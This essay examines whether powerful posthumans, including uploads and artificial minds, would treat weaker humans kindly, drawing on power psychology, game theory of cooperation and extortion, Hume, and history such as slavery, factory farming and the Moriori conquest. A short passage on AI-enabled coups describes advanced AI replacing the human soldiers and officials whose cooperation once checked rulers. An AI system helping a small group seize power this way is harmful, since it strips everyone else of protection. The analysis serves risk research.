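If bad people are more likely to get power, some of the bad behavior blamed on power may have been there from the start. The evidence from ordinary workplaces is fairly reassuring. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and checked how much power they had at work more than a decade later. They reported that selfish and combative people had done no better than others, because what they gained by intimidating colleagues they lost by being less generous, in about equal measure. Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) reported that people who seek power mostly want to control their own lives, more than they want to control others. Posthumans might already have that independence, which would remove one common reason for seeking power.

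Ruthless people are more constrained in an office, where there are rules and colleagues can complain or leave, than in a civil war, where an ambitious man who is willing to murder his friends may well do better. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative and sadistic traits have sometimes gained enormous power, and they suggest Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. It is hard to diagnose anyone from a biography, especially when the biographer already knows about the massacres, but their argument requires only that some such people exist and sometimes gain that much power.

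Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of people are malevolent and that they are five times as likely as anyone else to become rulers. About 5% of rulers will then be malevolent. In a world of 200 states, we should expect about ten malevolent rulers, each with neighbours who can resist or take in refugees. If a singleton (a single power governing the whole world) emerged in the future, there would be about a 5% chance that a malevolent person ruled everyone, with nobody outside to intervene.

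The ruler's character would also matter more if nothing constrained it. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, which happen at more or less random times. In 2005 they reported that these deaths changed countries' economic growth, but mainly in autocracies, so it seems to matter less who is in charge of a democracy.

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat. They also suggest that parents who choose among embryos could avoid malevolent traits, and that anyone building uploads should be careful about whose brain to copy first. This seems sensible, particularly for the first few posthumans, who might have great influence over the rest. Selecting for intelligence wouldn't prevent malevolence, since clever people are about as likely to be callous as anyone else. But whoever controlled the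 tests could use them to exclude political opponents, and even a perfect test would miss ordinary people whom power later made worse. A malevolent ruler might be able to do great harm just by being obeyed, without the terrible weapons that Persson and Savulescu's corrupt minority would need.

### Posthumans who depend on nobody weaker

Human rulers have always needed other people. Even Stalin needed soldiers, clerks and farmers, any of whom might refuse to work or do the job badly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a small group could use machines instead of the soldiers and officials whose support it would otherwise need. Posthumans could be similarly independent of humans. Being needed isn't always good for people, since slave-owners needed slaves. A posthuman that needed no human labour would have no reason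 to enslave anyone, but it would also lose nothing if humans starved.

Death is another check on power that posthumans might escape. It ends a tyrant's rule even when the people around him can't remove him, as is often the case. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. If he had lived another 500 years, those prisoners might have had to wait for a rebellion.

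Like other findings about human psychology, these apply best to altered humans. The builders of an upload would have to decide whether to simulate hormones such as testosterone. An artificial mind might be unaffected by power and behave the same way with a billion followers as with one, which would be reassuring if it behaved well with one.

Posthumans might also be able to change how they respond to power. If the feeling of power causes most of the harm, a ruler could stay in office and have a doctor remove the feeling. But people changed by power may not want to change back. Kipnis's managers presumably thought they were judging their workers fairly. A ruler who had come to despise humans might consider this contempt an insight and see no need for treatment.

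It would therefore be better to agree to the treatment in advance. Before anyone knew who the leaders would be, nearly everyone in Bendahan's second experiment said that leaders shouldn't take from their followers. Most of them would probably have agreed to bind themselves at that point if they could. Posthumans could make a similar agreement before any of them had much more power than the rest, though it would need to protect humans too. The same technology could also make things worse, because a ruler could use it to remove his own conscience if it got in his way.

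Posthumans would also have to deal with one another, and almost nobody has studied how powerful people treat their equals. Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues (2022), in *Rival or comrade?*, reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others and found only four that looked at dealings between powerful people. They think powerful people might compete with each other because they want the same things, or look after each other because they see themselves as one group. Humans could suffer either way, because rival posthumans might fight over land where humans lived and friendly ones might agree to divide it.

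### What would settle it

A better experiment would measure people's kindness first, then give real power to some of them, chosen at random, and keep them in charge for months. It would offer them new ways to help as well as to harm, and keep the leader's possible gain and the loss to each follower the same at every level of power. Some leaders would have to answer for their decisions, while others could act in secret and would have followers who could never repay them. If kind people stayed kind in secret, choosing the right posthumans would look much more promising. If they became steadily worse, Acton would be right about how power changes people, and choosing well would do little good without lasting limits on power. If only people who were unkind to begin with got worse, that would be a strong reason to develop the tests that Althaus and Baumann want.

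Researchers can't ethically make people dictators to study how power changes them, but history offers some substitutes. Hereditary monarchs aren't ordinary people, since they grow up expecting to rule, but they got their power by birth, so historians could compare them with rulers who fought their way to the top. If the two groups were about equally brutal when they faced similar threats and had similar freedom to act, ambition would explain less of the brutality and power itself would probably explain more. Historians could also compare how individual monarchs behaved before and after they escaped the control of a regent or a parliament.

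## Which kinds of kindness natural selection favours

People with power over others often abuse it, but people also sit up all night with sick babies and send money to strangers they will never meet. Evolutionary biologists have tried to explain how such help could spread when the helper gives something up. Their explanations depend on conditions, such as kinship or the ability to retaliate, that may not hold between posthumans and humans.

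Kindness can be sincere even if it has an evolutionary explanation. A father who carries his daughter out of a fire isn't thinking about his genes, and he is benevolent by any reasonable definition. Selection explains why feelings like his became common, which helps us predict when they might become rare.

### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread, a process now known as kin selection. His rule is:

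rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). If a woman gives up one child so that her sister can raise three more, rb is 1.5 and the gene spreads. If she does the same for a cousin, rb is 0.375 and the gene declines.

Kin selection can produce real concern for the powerless. Parents look after a newborn even though it can neither repay nor punish them. But this concern doesn't extend far beyond close relatives. Even if biological posthumans are our descendants, relatedness halves with every generation, so after ten generations it is about 1 in 1,000. A descendant also spreads no genes by supporting an ancestor who will have no more children.

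Feelings that evolved for relatives can extend to others. People adopt unrelated orphans and rescue kittens, probably in part because small, helpless creatures arouse feelings that evolved for babies. Posthumans who kept those feelings might extend them to us. This may be the best hope that kin selection offers humans, but such kindness would be a side effect. Selection could remove it if it reduced reproductive success enough, and a designer could remove it much faster.

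### Helping those who can help back

Unrelated individuals can also gain by helping each other, if each can rely on the other to return the help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together. But the farmer whose corn ripens later expects that his neighbour will have no reason to return the help once the first field is harvested. He therefore doesn't help, and both lose their harvests.

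If two farmers expect to live side by side for years, either can punish a betrayal by refusing to help again. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection could favour helping non-relatives in such conditions. Game theorists can work out how likely future meetings have to be for selection to favour helping.

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round they play again with probability w. A player gets T for betraying a partner who cooperates, R when both cooperate and P when both betray, where T > R > P. Each player cooperates until the other betrays, and then never cooperates again.

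The expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − w). A player who always cooperates therefore expects a total of R/(1 − w). One who betrays gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when:

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives:

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the calculation in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*.

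| Chance of another round | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from betraying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | about 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |

Above the threshold, cooperation can last, but it may never start. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter on a Northwestern University mathematics site, notes that constant betrayal by both players is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. If both know in advance which round will be the last, cooperation collapses. Each will betray in that round whatever has happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

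### When the weaker side can't retaliate

If one player is so weak that it can barely retaliate, the strong player still gets 4 when the two are hostile, and its other payoffs stay the same. Its threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the strong player would have no selfish reason to cooperate even if the two were certain to keep interacting forever.

The threshold rises as the weaker side loses the ability to retaliate. If hostility gives the strong player 2 points, the threshold is about 0.67, and at 2.5 points it is 0.8. At 3 points hostility is as good as peace, and the threshold reaches 1. Posthumans with very long lives might expect to deal with one another for thousands of years, so w would be close to 1 and they could cooperate well with each other. But their long lives wouldn't help humans if hostility towards humans gave posthumans 4 points.

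A strong ally could help. If another posthuman punished attacks on humans severely enough to cut the attacker's payoff from 4 to 2, the threshold would fall back to about 0.67, but the ally would need a reason to punish the attacker.

In 1751 Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined a similar situation. A rational species lives among us but is so weak in body and mind that it can never make us feel the effects of its resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no limits on us, and that they could own nothing against our will: "Whatever we covet, they must instantly resign." *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures can still resent their position, even though they have no part in the conventions that create rights.

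For Hume, justice exists because it is useful, and a strong player who gets a payoff of 4 from hostility has no use for it. One objection is that robbing weaker creatures would obviously wrong them, so there must be more to justice than usefulness. That may well be right, but it wouldn't protect the creatures unless it also moved the people who wanted to rob them.

Hume left compassion as the only protection for the weak, and he knew that it could fail. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over "Indians" had tempted them to imagine that they held this kind of power, and to abandon even compassion. He also saw that the strong may not stay united. He thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually break up the alliance by winning men over. Humans might win allies among posthumans in the same way.

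### Extortion and generosity

Weak partners who still have something to offer may instead be exploited. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force the other to accept an unfairly small share of the gains from cooperation.

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3 and 1 as before, with 0 for a cooperator whose partner betrays him. The extorter chooses her moves by the following probabilities:

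| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both betrayed | 0 |

If both players betray each other, each gets 1 point a round. Whatever the other player does, the extorter's average gain above 1 point will be three times the other player's. The other player does best by always cooperating, which gives him about 1.91 points a round and the extorter about 3.73. If both had cooperated, each would have got 3.

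Neither a longer memory nor skill at finding the best reply helps the extorter's opponent, because his best reply is to give in. His only hope is to realise that she could change her strategy, and to refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But if the extorter has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing hurts him and achieves nothing.

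The extortioner still has to leave the other player something. As she demands a larger multiple, his best score falls towards 1 and he loses less by refusing, so extortion works only on people whose cooperation is worth having.

Experiments with human players have given mixed results. In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski reported that extortion beat people individually but earned less than generosity, because people punished it by cooperating less. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that in a long series of rounds a computer did better against people with an extortionate strategy than with a generous one. A longer game may give people more time to learn that resisting doesn't work.

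Extortion does much worse when successful strategies spread through a population, because extorters then meet one another. Two extorters end up constantly betraying each other and get 1 point each per round, while two cooperators get 3 each. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies usually win instead (*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2013). A generous player keeps cooperating with a cooperative partner, punishes betrayal mildly and never outscores her partner. If a breakdown in cooperation reduces her average score by 1 point, it reduces her partner's by a smaller amount, χ.

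However, she can't be too generous. In a population of N players, selection will never favour replacing her strategy with another as long as:

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

For a generous strategy to be robust in a population of 100 players, an opponent who exploits the generous player must lose at least 0.51 times as much as she does. This ratio, χ, must be at least 0.8 with three players. With two players it would have to be 1, so both would lose equally and she wouldn't be generous at all. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, extorters were common in very small populations. Larger populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

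This is encouraging about how a large society of posthumans might treat its own members, but less so about a world with only two or three posthumans. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* gives more reason for hope about small populations. It describes strategies, called friendly rivals, that cooperate with one another without letting an opponent get ahead, and that resist replacement in populations of any size.

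The results also depend on which strategies researchers include. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of computer tournaments with 195 strategies and found that no single strategy did well in every kind of setting. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton concluded in 1981 that tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, was evolutionarily stable, but Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, noted that others had made different claims.

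A more serious limitation is that Stewart and Plotkin's players all belong to one population and face the same payoffs, which might not be true of humans and posthumans. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution within a population, though it can help cooperation get started. Extortion does much better between two separate populations, where extorters don't have to play each other. A host species, for example, could use it to enslave the organisms that live inside it. Posthumans could likewise be generous to one another while extorting whatever they could from humans.

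### Kindness and war

According to Caleiro's *Altruism* (2021), many accounts of altruism hold that conflict between groups causes cooperation within them. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles developed a well-known version of this view in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007).

"The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War" simulated small groups of early humans. Each person was either altruistic or selfish towards the group, and either hostile or tolerant towards outsiders. Altruists did worse than their selfish neighbours because they made sacrifices for benefits that everyone shared. Hostile people missed chances to trade and risked dying in battle. But groups with many hostile altruists tended to win wars and replace the losers, so altruism and hostility could spread together, though neither could spread alone. The simulated populations were usually either warlike and altruistic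 or peaceful and selfish. Powerless outsiders would most need people who were both altruistic and tolerant, but such people did badly in the simulation.

Critics doubt that early wars were common enough for Choi and Bowles's theory to hold. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. More than half had a single killer, and almost two-thirds resulted from accidents, executions within the group, or quarrels between individuals or families. This evidence weakens one of the theory's main assumptions but doesn't refute the theory, because recent foragers may be more peaceful than ancient ones. Steven Pinker has objected that men often fight for plunder or status, or because someone forces them to, rather than out of altruism. Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune argued in 2016 that people in experiments favour their own group but show little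 wish to attack the other one.

Even if war did make people altruistic, they might stay altruistic without it. A posthuman could inherit the generosity and have the hostility removed. Judging by the model, such posthumans would be at a disadvantage if others kept both traits, but only if wars between posthumans still depended on individual courage and sacrifice.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks violence made us gentler in a different way. He distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from planned aggression, which is calmer and has a goal. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) he argues that humans have unusually little reactive aggression but a great capacity for the planned kind. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that chimpanzees attack members of their own communities hundreds of times as often as people in small-scale societies do.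 He thinks reactive aggression declined in humans because, over the last 300,000 years or so, men who could talk and plan together killed the bullies in their groups, and calmer men left more descendants.

A calm temper makes people better neighbours, but it offers little protection to the weak. Someone who plans an attack can wait until the victim is unable to fight back. In a 2014 study of killings between chimpanzee communities, Michael Wilson and colleagues found that attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. Posthumans might never lose their tempers with humans and still decide to kill them.

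Wrangham's distinction has critics. Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that psychologists should abandon a very similar one, because many acts involve both anger and calculation. A man may brood over an insult for weeks and then plan a murder. Other researchers accept that humans became tamer but doubt that executions were the main reason. Brian Hare, for example, puts more weight on the advantages of being friendly. Executions leave few clear traces in the fossil record, so the evidence for their role is mostly indirect.

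If Wrangham is right, people became gentler partly because the weak could gang up on the strong. Ordinary humans would find it much harder to do this to a posthuman with back-up copies of itself.

### From cells to states

Cooperating units have grown much larger over the history of life. According to the Cultural Evolution Society's *Cooperation*, all the major transitions in evolution involved new cooperative structures, such as bodies made of many cells. Tomasik traces this growth through tribes, cities and nations, and asks whether it will end in a world government.

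The cells in a body cooperate without caring about one another, so their cooperation isn't a form of kindness. Some die for the benefit of the body, as the cells between the fingers do when a human hand develops in the womb. Cooperation between an animal's cells doesn't make the animal gentle towards others either, since a lion relies on it to kill a zebra.

Ants are a closer comparison with states. Tomasik notes that workers in some supercolonies help any queen, even one they are not especially related to, so cooperation can extend well beyond the family. But when two supercolonies of Argentine ants meet in southern California, they fight, and huge numbers die along the border.

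There is more to be said for human societies than for ant colonies, because reciprocity between people can lead to care. Hume thought that the rules of justice began within families, extended to whole societies and then reached across borders as people came to know and trade with one another. Strangers who trade may become friends. Courts that exist mainly to protect merchants may also protect orphans, because it is simpler to have one law for everybody.

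However, Hume said that justice widens for "mutual convenience and advantage", so the weak creatures he described would remain outside it however large society became. The growth of cooperation is good evidence that reciprocity can extend to very large groups, but much weaker evidence that concern for the powerless grows too.

A world government would be unusual in having no rivals. If groups cooperate internally because they have enemies, its members might start to quarrel. But it could also spend on the helpless what states now spend on defence. No such government has ever existed, so it is very hard to say which effect would be stronger.

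### Copies, inspection and promises

Kin selection would be extremely powerful among posthumans who could copy themselves, because exact copies have a relatedness of 1. Hamilton's rule then becomes b > c, so selection would favour helping a copy whenever it gained more than the helper lost. Copies might also reason their way to cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that a player facing her own replica in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, because the replica will do whatever she does. Other philosophers reply that her choice doesn't cause the replica's, so she still does better by betraying it.

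Neither argument would help humans, who wouldn't be copies of any posthuman. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found a similar favouritism in simulations. They trained some new strategies with an evolutionary process and tested them alongside many existing ones. The strategies that best resisted invaders had developed a "handshake", a sequence of moves that let them recognise their own kind. A population like that might treat its members very well and everyone else consistently badly.

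If posthumans could inspect one another's motives, strangers could cooperate even if they met only once. The philosopher Peter Danielson recommends that such agents cooperate with anyone who would cooperate in return but would retaliate against betrayal. Under his rule, they betray everyone else, including people who would cooperate no matter what. A human who couldn't retaliate would be in much the same position, so a posthuman following the rule would exploit him. Inspection can also fail between equals, because two programs that each wait to see what the other will do may loop forever.

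Binding promises would solve the problem of Hume's farmers, since the neighbour could commit himself to returning the help before the harvest began. But an extorter could also bind herself to carry out a threat, and her victim is more likely to give in if he knows that she can't back down.

Timing would matter most for humans. Hume's creatures have nothing to bargain with, but people who were about to become powerless might still have something posthumans wanted, and could trade it for a promise that posthumans couldn't later break. This is perhaps the only mechanism based on self-interest that could protect people long after they had lost the ability to retaliate. They would have to secure the promise before they lost that ability, and make sure it also bound the posthumans' copies and successors.

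### How to test these explanations

A more useful simulation would have a strong population and a weak one that could neither repay the strong nor retaliate. The strong would start with a mixture of motives, and researchers would test whether care for the weak lasted when it took substantial resources. They could then add wars among the strong, or let the strong choose their partners and inspect one another. If care survived only because it impressed potential partners, posthumans' care for humans would depend on what posthumans happened to admire. If it survived as a by-product of feelings for children, it would depend heavily on whether posthumans kept those feelings.

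Archaeologists could also test whether kindness within groups is connected with war. At Shanidar Cave in Iraq, they found the skeleton of a Neanderthal man who had lived for years with a withered arm and was probably blind in one eye. Others very likely helped him, though he may have repaid them with knowledge or skill. One case is weak evidence, but researchers could compare many sites to see whether signs of long-term care are more common where weapon wounds are also common. If peaceful groups looked after their disabled members just as well, there would be less reason to think that posthumans would need enemies to be kind.

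## How people have treated the weak as their power grew

Human history is the nearest available test of what happens when a species gains enormous power, because people have become far more powerful while their brains have changed very little in the past 50,000 years. Whoever looked after the Neanderthal man at Shanidar had fire and stone tools, and people now have antibiotics, cargo ships and nuclear weapons. If power alone made people kinder or crueller to those who can't resist them, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

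### What has improved

The longest series of figures is for homicide. In 2003 the criminologist Manuel Eisner compiled estimates from coroners' rolls and court records. For England he found about 23 killings a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and about one in the twentieth. The medieval rate is uncertain because population figures for the period are partly guesswork. Doctors now save many people who would once have died of a stab wound, but most of the fall came before 1800, when doctors could do little for a punctured lung.

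However, a typical medieval killing was a fight between two men that either might have won. The decline in such killings suggests that people can learn not to kill their equals, or that a strong state can stop them.

Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750. In Jamaica in 1800, slaves made up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Britain began to abolish slavery in most of its colonies in 1834, and the United States followed in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Mauritania was the last country to abolish it, in 1981. The practice hasn't disappeared, and the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people, or about 3.5 in every thousand, were in forced labour in 2021.

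Greater power at first made slavery worse. Better ships and a growing market for sugar helped Europeans carry off about 12.5 million Africans, more than four-fifths of them after 1700. Then Britain, the strongest naval power, turned against the trade. Few great powers have given up as much for people who could do little for them in return. In 1999 the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain spent nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years on suppressing the trade, and lost about 5,000 lives.

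Historians disagree about how much kindness had to do with Britain's abolition of slavery. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies became less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The slaves also had some power of their own. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed its abolition act less than two years later. The act granted £20 million in compensation to the owners and none to the slaves.

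Small children can't rebel, so laws that protect them are a clearer example of concern for the weak. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children, and more than 60 others have since done the same. But every voter was once a child and most become parents, so concern for children arises more easily than concern for strangers.

### Reason and security

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer tried to explain why concern spreads to those who can't demand it. He argued that people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it suits me" doesn't persuade anyone else, so they offer reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position. Once they accept such reasons within the tribe, they find it hard to explain why the reasons shouldn't also apply to outsiders, or to other species. Singer compared reasoning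 to an escalator because someone who steps on may go further than she intended.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker adopted the escalator metaphor and tried to explain why moral concern had begun to widen faster. Printing let people read about lives unlike their own, and schools trained them to think about hypothetical cases. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, mostly on questions requiring abstract thought, and he suggests that this kind of thinking made people better at seeing others' perspectives. He also credits effective states, trade and the growing influence of women.

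This resembles the argument from moral knowledge, but it works even if there are no moral truths, as long as there is an audience that expects consistent reasons. Plantation owners eventually had to convince voters in Britain, though they never had to convince their slaves of anything.

Reasoning can also lead people to treat the weak worse. Germany had some of the world's best universities in 1933, and its doctors and lawyers later helped organise mass murder. The campaigns against slavery and judicial torture began more than a century before anyone measured a rise in IQ. Reasoning probably did more to extend concern that people already felt than to create it.

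Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a different explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They ask how people whose ancestors evolved in competing groups could have come to believe in human rights or care about animals. They argue that evolution didn't fix how exclusive human morality is. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet only when they detect predators nearby. Similarly, they argue, people become suspicious of outsiders when they encounter signs of disease, scarcity or attack, and can adopt a more inclusive morality when they are safe and have more than they need.

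If they are right, moral progress is real but people can lose it, and an imagined shortage or threat can be enough to make that happen. In 1994, broadcasters in Rwanda told listeners that the Tutsi were cockroaches who planned to enslave them. A politician who persuades people that outsiders carry disease may provoke much the same reaction as a real epidemic would.

Posthumans who never fell ill or went hungry would seem to have ideal conditions for inclusive morality, provided they kept the human tendency to extend moral concern more widely when secure. But other posthumans could still threaten them, and if uploads copied themselves until each had only enough to subsist, they would have no resources to spare. Security also doesn't guarantee concern for the weak, since some of the safest and richest societies in history built the first factory farms.

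### Has war declined?

No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Pinker reports that the yearly rate of battle deaths fell from about 22 per 100,000 people in 1950 to fewer than one in the early 2000s. He sees this as part of a long decline in violence.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb objected in 2016 that a few enormous wars account for most war deaths. Averaging over several quiet decades therefore badly underestimates the danger. They found no trend in the gaps between very large wars over two thousand years.

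Eighty years of relative peace give us only slightly more reason to believe that people have become less likely to start very large wars. Suppose wars that kill more than ten million people break out at random, once a century on average. The chance of getting through eighty years without one is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. If people had become half as likely to start such wars, the chance would rise only to about 67%. At the old rate, the peace would have to last about 300 years before the chance of it happening by luck fell below 5%.

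Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) found no steady decline in how often states start fighting and no decline at all in how deadly their wars become. Braumoeller also objected to dividing war deaths by world population. That rate correctly measures a person's risk of dying in a war, but it can fall just because more babies are born in countries at peace, while governments may be as ready to fight as ever.

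Pinker has replied that he was describing a past decline in violence and never promised that it would continue. That is fair. A person born in 1950 did face less danger from war than one born in 1900, but it's much harder to show that people have become less warlike.

Recent figures don't support his view. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. About 129,000 people died in battle that year, or 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide, a higher rate than in the early 2000s but far lower than in 1950. In any case, nuclear powers may avoid fighting each other because they fear retaliation, and the weak can't make them fear it.

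### Ten times as many animals

Farmed animals can't vote, rebel or hit back. People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That is about 11 animals per person, up from about three in 1961, when the total was 8.6 billion according to Plant Based News, a campaigning outlet. The 1961 figure deserves some caution, but it roughly fits the "almost ten-fold" rise, to 77 billion, in Compassion in World Farming's *Nine Food Production Patterns*.

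*Animal Lives Affected by Meat Consumption Trends in the G20 Countries* traces this increase across the largest economies. Fish farming has also grown: in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimate that the number of farmed fish killed has risen nine-fold since 1990.

| Animals killed in a year | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
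| Land animals, worldwide | 8.6 billion (1961) | 87.9 billion (2024) |
| Poultry, for meat eaten in G20 countries | about 5 billion (1961) | about 50 billion (2020) |
| Pigs, for meat eaten in G20 countries | about 187 million (1961) | about 738 million (2020) |
| Farmed fish, worldwide | about 14 billion (1990) | about 124 billion (2019) |

Even these totals are too low. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that they leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills because they will never lay eggs. But the number of animals killed exaggerates the growth in meat-eating. The weight of meat produced rose more slowly, only about five-fold between 1961 and 2018, because people switched to chicken and a chicken is much smaller than a cow.

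Farmers also changed how the animals live. Between 1960 and 2010, the number of chickens alive at any time grew five-fold and the meat produced per bird each year rose from 1.7 to 4 kilograms, according to *Income Disparities and the Global Distribution of Intensively Farmed Chicken and Pigs*. The human population grew only 2.3-fold over the same period. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that 74% of farmed land animals are in factory farms, according to Green Queen. Greater knowledge made factory farming possible. Hens kept indoors developed weak bones from lack of sunlight until farmers learned to add vitamin D to their feed.

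Legal protection grew over the same period. *Defining a Farmed Animal* (Javanaud and Poore, 2026) describes a European Union directive that gives farmed animals general protection against "unnecessary pain, suffering, or injury" but excludes invertebrates such as farmed crabs and prawns. The main American law on humane slaughter covers cattle, pigs and sheep but not poultry, so it excludes nearly all the land animals that Americans kill.

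Cruelty for its own sake has probably become rarer. Britain outlawed bear-baiting and cockfighting in 1835, and a crowd that paid to watch either would now disgust most people. But the suffering caused by indifference has grown vastly. Hardly anyone who buys a chicken wants it to have suffered, and some of the suffering doesn't benefit the buyer. A study cited by Plant Based News found that the meat of about 18 billion animals goes uneaten each year, roughly a fifth of the total.

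Some people defend farming on the ground that the animals would otherwise never have lived. That is reasonable for a cow in a meadow, but less so for a sow that spends her life in a crate too narrow to turn around in. Posthumans might not want to eat humans, and humans could at least complain, but it should worry us that people were willing to treat animals this way just for cheaper meat.

### The Chatham Islands in 1835

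The differences between people and animals may not fully explain why people treat animals badly. One of the clearest cases of unequal power involves two peoples with common Polynesian ancestors.

The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, sometime between 1000 and 1400. Soon afterwards an ancestor called Nunuku forbade them to kill one another. According to the history that the New Zealand Government and the Moriori agreed on in the *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), the Moriori largely kept Nunuku's law and shunned the few who broke it.

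In late 1835 about 900 members of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship. Rivals had driven them from their land during wars in which tribes with more muskets overran tribes with fewer. *The British*, an article in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, reports that they landed weak from the voyage and that the Moriori nursed them back to health. Parties of Māori warriors with muskets, clubs and tomahawks then walked through the islands and took possession of them.

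About 1,000 Moriori met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight, and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders argued that Nunuku's law was a covenant with the gods, and they prevailed. When the Moriori went home, the newcomers attacked. They killed about 300 people, a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest, forbidding them to marry or have children. Only 101 Moriori remained in 1862. According to Moriori elders, 1,561 had died by 1863, some from European diseases and some from what they called *kongenge*, or despair.

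Muskets made the Māori conquest of the Moriori on the Chatham Islands easier but don't fully explain it, because the Moriori had the numbers to resist and chose not to. The conquest is therefore better evidence of how people treat others who won't retaliate than of how better weapons change those who hold them. On the mainland, Māori conquerors often secured their rights to land partly by marrying into the defeated group, but on the Chathams, where they could take the land without such marriages, they generally banned them.

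Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* describes how enslaved Moriori grew potatoes and other vegetables, which their owners sold to whalers and to the Australian goldfields. Some Moriori survived, in dreadful conditions, because their owners needed their labour.

The British, who had just passed their law against slavery, did very little. Their representative in New Zealand warned in 1836 that the expedition would probably end in "extermination or enslavement". Britain annexed the islands in 1842 without asking how the inhabitants were living, and its first official didn't arrive until 1855. The resident magistrate proclaimed the slaves free in 1863. Seven years later a court awarded 97.3% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, most of whom had already gone back to the mainland. Britain spent a fortune fighting the Atlantic slave trade, whose victims campaigners at home had heard about, but ignored slavery in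 one of its own colonies for two decades.

Māori Anglican teachers came to the islands in 1841, and the widespread killing stopped soon afterwards, although the Moriori were no stronger than before. A change in beliefs appears to have helped end the killing, but slavery continued. The Moriori survived as a people, and their trust now has about 2,000 registered members. In 2021 Parliament passed their settlement into law, with an apology for the failure to end their enslavement and for helping to spread the idea that they were an inferior race that had died out (Waatea News, *Moriori settlement passes into law*, 2021).

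### Slavery or slaughter

In 2002 the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi wrote that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". They thought humans might expect this and attack first. They therefore wanted an international treaty to treat human cloning and inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity.

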